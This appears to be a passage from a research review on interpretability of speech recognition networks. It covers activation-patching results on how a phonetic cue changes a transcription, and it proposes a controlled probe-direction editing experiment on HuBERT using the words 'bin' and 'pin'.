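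In layers 1 to 5, replacing the output of a layer's feed-forward part (its MLP) at the [l] of *leaflet* could change the network's spelling from *thim* to *thin*. The swap had to cover about seven frames around the sound, as replacing one frame did not change the spelling. Replacing the whole word worked no better than replacing the sound. From layer 6 onwards, only swaps in *thi[m]* itself worked. Two attention heads, in layers 4 and 5, appeared to carry the information from the following consonant to the [m]. These results show how a phonetic cue in one word affects the network's spelling of another, which a probe score could not show.

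The evidence is strong for this pair of recordings but narrow. The feed-forward results were similar in several other examples, but the important attention heads varied. The recognizer's choice between transcriptions of these phrases was also close. In two other carrier sentences, it transcribed the "thi[m]" in "thi[m] leaflet" as *thin* and *then*, so a fairly small change may have been enough to change the result. [p] and [l] also differ in more than where speakers form them, and the swap transferred everything the component had computed about the sound. Swapping between *packet* and another word whose first sound is also made with the lips would show how much of the effect depends on where the sound is formed.

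### The missing experiment

Causal tests on phonemes or words in networks that receive audio are rare. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Pouw and colleagues changed activations inside such a network and measured the network's own choice between two phonemes. No experiment changed only the direction that a phoneme probe had found. A researcher could try this with the words *bin* and *pin* and a HuBERT model fine-tuned to transcribe speech.

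Many speakers would record "The next word is *bin*" and "The next word is *pin*", and the researcher would keep the recordings that the network transcribes correctly. A linear probe would learn to separate /b/ from /p/ on other speakers and other words, which gives a direction $u$ of length 1. For each frame $t$ of the /b/ in *bin*, the edit would be

$$h'_t=h_t+(u\cdot g-u\cdot h_t)\,u$$

where $g$ is the average activation of the /p/ in the same speaker's *pin*. The edited frame then has the /p/'s value along $u$ and keeps its own values in every other direction. The later layers would run as usual, and the effect would be

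$$\Delta=\log\frac{P'(\textit{pin})}{P'(\textit{bin})}-\log\frac{P(\textit{pin})}{P(\textit{bin})}$$

with $P$ and $P'$ as the probabilities of the two complete transcripts before and after the edit. If the network uses the probe's direction, $\Delta$ should be positive, and the reverse edit should turn *pin* into *bin*. The probability of unrelated words such as *win* should hardly change. If it rises sharply, the edit has done wider damage.

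Several controls would help rule out other explanations. Moving the frames equally far in random directions, or swapping values between two recordings of *bin*, should have little effect. The researcher could also vary the size of the edit, as *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* did when steering a text model from one initial consonant to another. Removing $u$ should make the network confuse *bin* with *pin* but still distinguish both from *win*, and restoring it should bring back the correct answers.

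If the edit fails, the researcher can swap the consonant's entire activations. If the swap works, that would suggest that the network uses information about the consonant but not along the probe's direction. If the swap also fails, the researcher can extend it to neighbouring frames and try earlier layers to test for backup copies of the information. For a HuBERT without transcription training, the researcher would measure changes in its cluster predictions for masked frames near the consonant, since predicting these clusters is the only task it has learned.
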